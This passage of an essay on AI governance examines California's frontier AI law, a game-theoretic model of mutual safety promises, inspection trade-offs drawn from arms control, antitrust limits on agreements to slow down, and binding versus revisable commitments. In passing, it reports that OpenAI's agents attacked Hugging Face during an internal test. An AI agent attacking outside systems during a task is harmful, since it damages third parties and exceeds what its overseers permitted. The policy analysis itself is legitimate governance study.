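For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than an hour's sales, while the European maximum is about 11 days'. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which California's law doesn't allow. American penalties could add up over several violations, and a finding of guilt might hurt a company more than the fine. But fines alone couldn't make a long pause the cheaper choice in either state.

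California's legislators chose lenient rules. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that lowered the maximum penalty, previously $10 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and kept assessments of internally used models confidential. Rivals therefore can't see the assessments from which they could learn the most about what a company is doing before release.

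The developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises but sets no minimum level of safety, it gives them a reason to promise less. thezvi takes Anthropic's separate document for California as evidence that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real". He also doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

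OpenAI may provide an early test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, relays a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so. The written policy gave outsiders a specific sentence to hold the company to. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state is alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These legal grounds are much older and broader than a broken framework, and OpenAI can't escape them by editing a policy. Amodei wants any new law to leave this kind of liability intact, so that a careless company couldn't defend itself by showing that it had complied.

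Legislators can strengthen or undo all of this. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress have yet to pass. But President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

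### Promises made in pairs

If two developers make a safety promise to each other, each has a reason to hold the other to it. *Voluntary safety commitments* models this as a race of about 100 rounds between two teams. In each round, they split an income of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A safe team pays 1 per round for precautions, and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish wins 10,000, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The table gives average earnings per round.

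| Chance that an unsafe winner loses everything | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both teams unsafe | 61.6 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe team against a safe one | 121.9 | 76.2 | 15.2 |
| Safe team against an unsafe one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the race, the teams can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. There are five strategies:

- An honest risk-taker refuses to commit and develops unsafely.
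- A cheat commits and then develops unsafely.
- An independent never commits but is always safe.
- A plain committer is safe with a partner who commits and unsafe with anyone else.
- A punisher does the same, and also punishes a partner who cheats.

In a population of 100 players who could copy whichever strategies earned more, honest risk-takers took over at low risk and punishers at intermediate risk. At high risk, independents took over, because acting safely then earns enough without a contract.

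The intermediate case is a prisoner's dilemma. Commitment helps because honest risk-takers can't exploit anyone. When a punisher meets one, it develops unsafely too, and both earn 38.5. Two punishers earn 51 each, minus what they give up to commit, so in the 50% column committing is worthwhile if they give up less than 12.5 per round.

Cheats are the remaining problem, and the outcome depends on how efficiently their partners can punish them. In one version, punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3. The cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. If punishing also slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops moving and the cheat can still win, so some cheats survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results. A smaller penalty of 0.5 works less well because it only slows the cheat to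 its safe partner's speed.

The paper favours this over punishing all unsafe development, which in the low-risk case would suppress risks that benefit developers on average. But the model leaves out bystanders. If a disaster also hurt the public, punishing uncommitted risk-takers could be right even when they expect to profit. The model also assumes that partners notice cheating, and it doesn't explain how one company would slow another down, though the paper suggests contracts and damage to the cheat's reputation. Finally, the model uses a population of 100 imitators, which is very different from a handful of AI companies.

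The White House accord of September 2026 is a mutual commitment with no agreed penalty for companies that cheat. Its signatories all promised "robust internal controls", but the accord is voluntary.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these arrangements require someone to inspect the company. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the need for inspection is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected side can safely allow, no deal is possible.

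Without this trade-off, their model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected side can accept enough inspection to make cheating pointless. Their account of Iraq illustrates the trade-off. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count without anybody's permission.

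The evidence of an AI company's safety is often in the same place as its secrets. Suppose two developers each promise to test as long as the other does. With the payoffs used earlier, in which each gets 3 if both race, these promises deter cheating only if each developer is right more than two-thirds of the time about whether the other is testing.

| What inspectors see | Chance of a correct judgment | Value of leaked secrets | Payoff if both test |
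|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 55% | 0 | None, because both would cheat |
| Logs and staff interviews | 75% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Everything, including model design | 95% | 4 | 1.8 |

Only the middle level works. If logs and interviews leaked secrets worth 2.5, the payoff would fall to 2.5 and the developers would race. METR's access to Anthropic, which normally excludes model architecture, resembles the middle level. An evaluator that belongs to neither rival also leaks less than a rival's own inspectors would, an advantage states often lack.

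Everybody can see whether a company has released a model, much as they can see a warship, so rivals can check a promise not to release one without inspectors. They would need inspectors to check promises about training or internal use. Internal use can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. So a promise not to release a model may leave out much of the danger, even though it is the easiest kind to check.

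### Where competition law gets in the way

A company that slows down alone faces little risk under competition law, but one that agrees with rivals to slow down might be breaking it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh the restriction's benefits against its harms. The firm thinks a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

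In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A professional society had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument in a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. They claim that an agreement formed when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Public praise is weak evidence of a contract, but if the claim succeeded, responding to a rival's refusal would become risky.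 Competition law is thus hardest on conditional and mutual promises, which work best in the prisoner's dilemma. Courts also won't enforce an illegal contract, so the penalties in a pacing agreement might be unenforceable.

Not everyone thinks antitrust law is so strict. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials generally see no need for an exemption, and that the department will meet any laboratory that has a concern. But the government's 2014 assurance covers sharing information on cyber threats, and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A Senate proposal described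 in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* would protect the sharing of information about dangers such as loss of control, but that is also much narrower than protecting an agreement to slow down.

Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that agreed to meet a common safety standard and go no further might face similar penalties. A waiting period set by law would avoid most of these problems, because companies would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement among themselves.

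### Binding oneself too tightly

A commitment that nobody can change will eventually require something foolish. When a technology is new, people can't yet tell which precautions matter, and by the time they can, it may be too late to impose them. *Voluntary safety commitments* calls this a double bind. Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards two levels beyond its current models, a practice the company later dropped as "overly rigid".

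Suppose there is a 30% chance that new research makes a promised safeguard pointless, and that keeping it would then waste 10 units. A binding promise therefore wastes 3 units on average. A company that stays free to change its mind may instead drop a safeguard that is still needed, which does 50 units of harm. The binding promise is better if the company would wrongly drop the safeguard more than 6% of the time, and Anthropic's record suggests that the chance is often higher than that. But if the safeguard were a year-long halt that would waste 200 units, the threshold would be 120%, so a binding promise would never be worthwhile.

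A company can bind itself to a procedure for changing the promise instead of to the promise itself. It could require an outside body to approve any weakening, or give six months' notice before one takes effect. With six months' notice, Anthropic's old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work would have applied until late August 2026, so critics and rivals could have seen whether any model crossed it by then. The notice period would also have delayed improvements to the policy, unless it applied only to changes that weakened the policy. Someone other than the company would then have to decide which changes those were, since the company would prefer to call most changes improvements.
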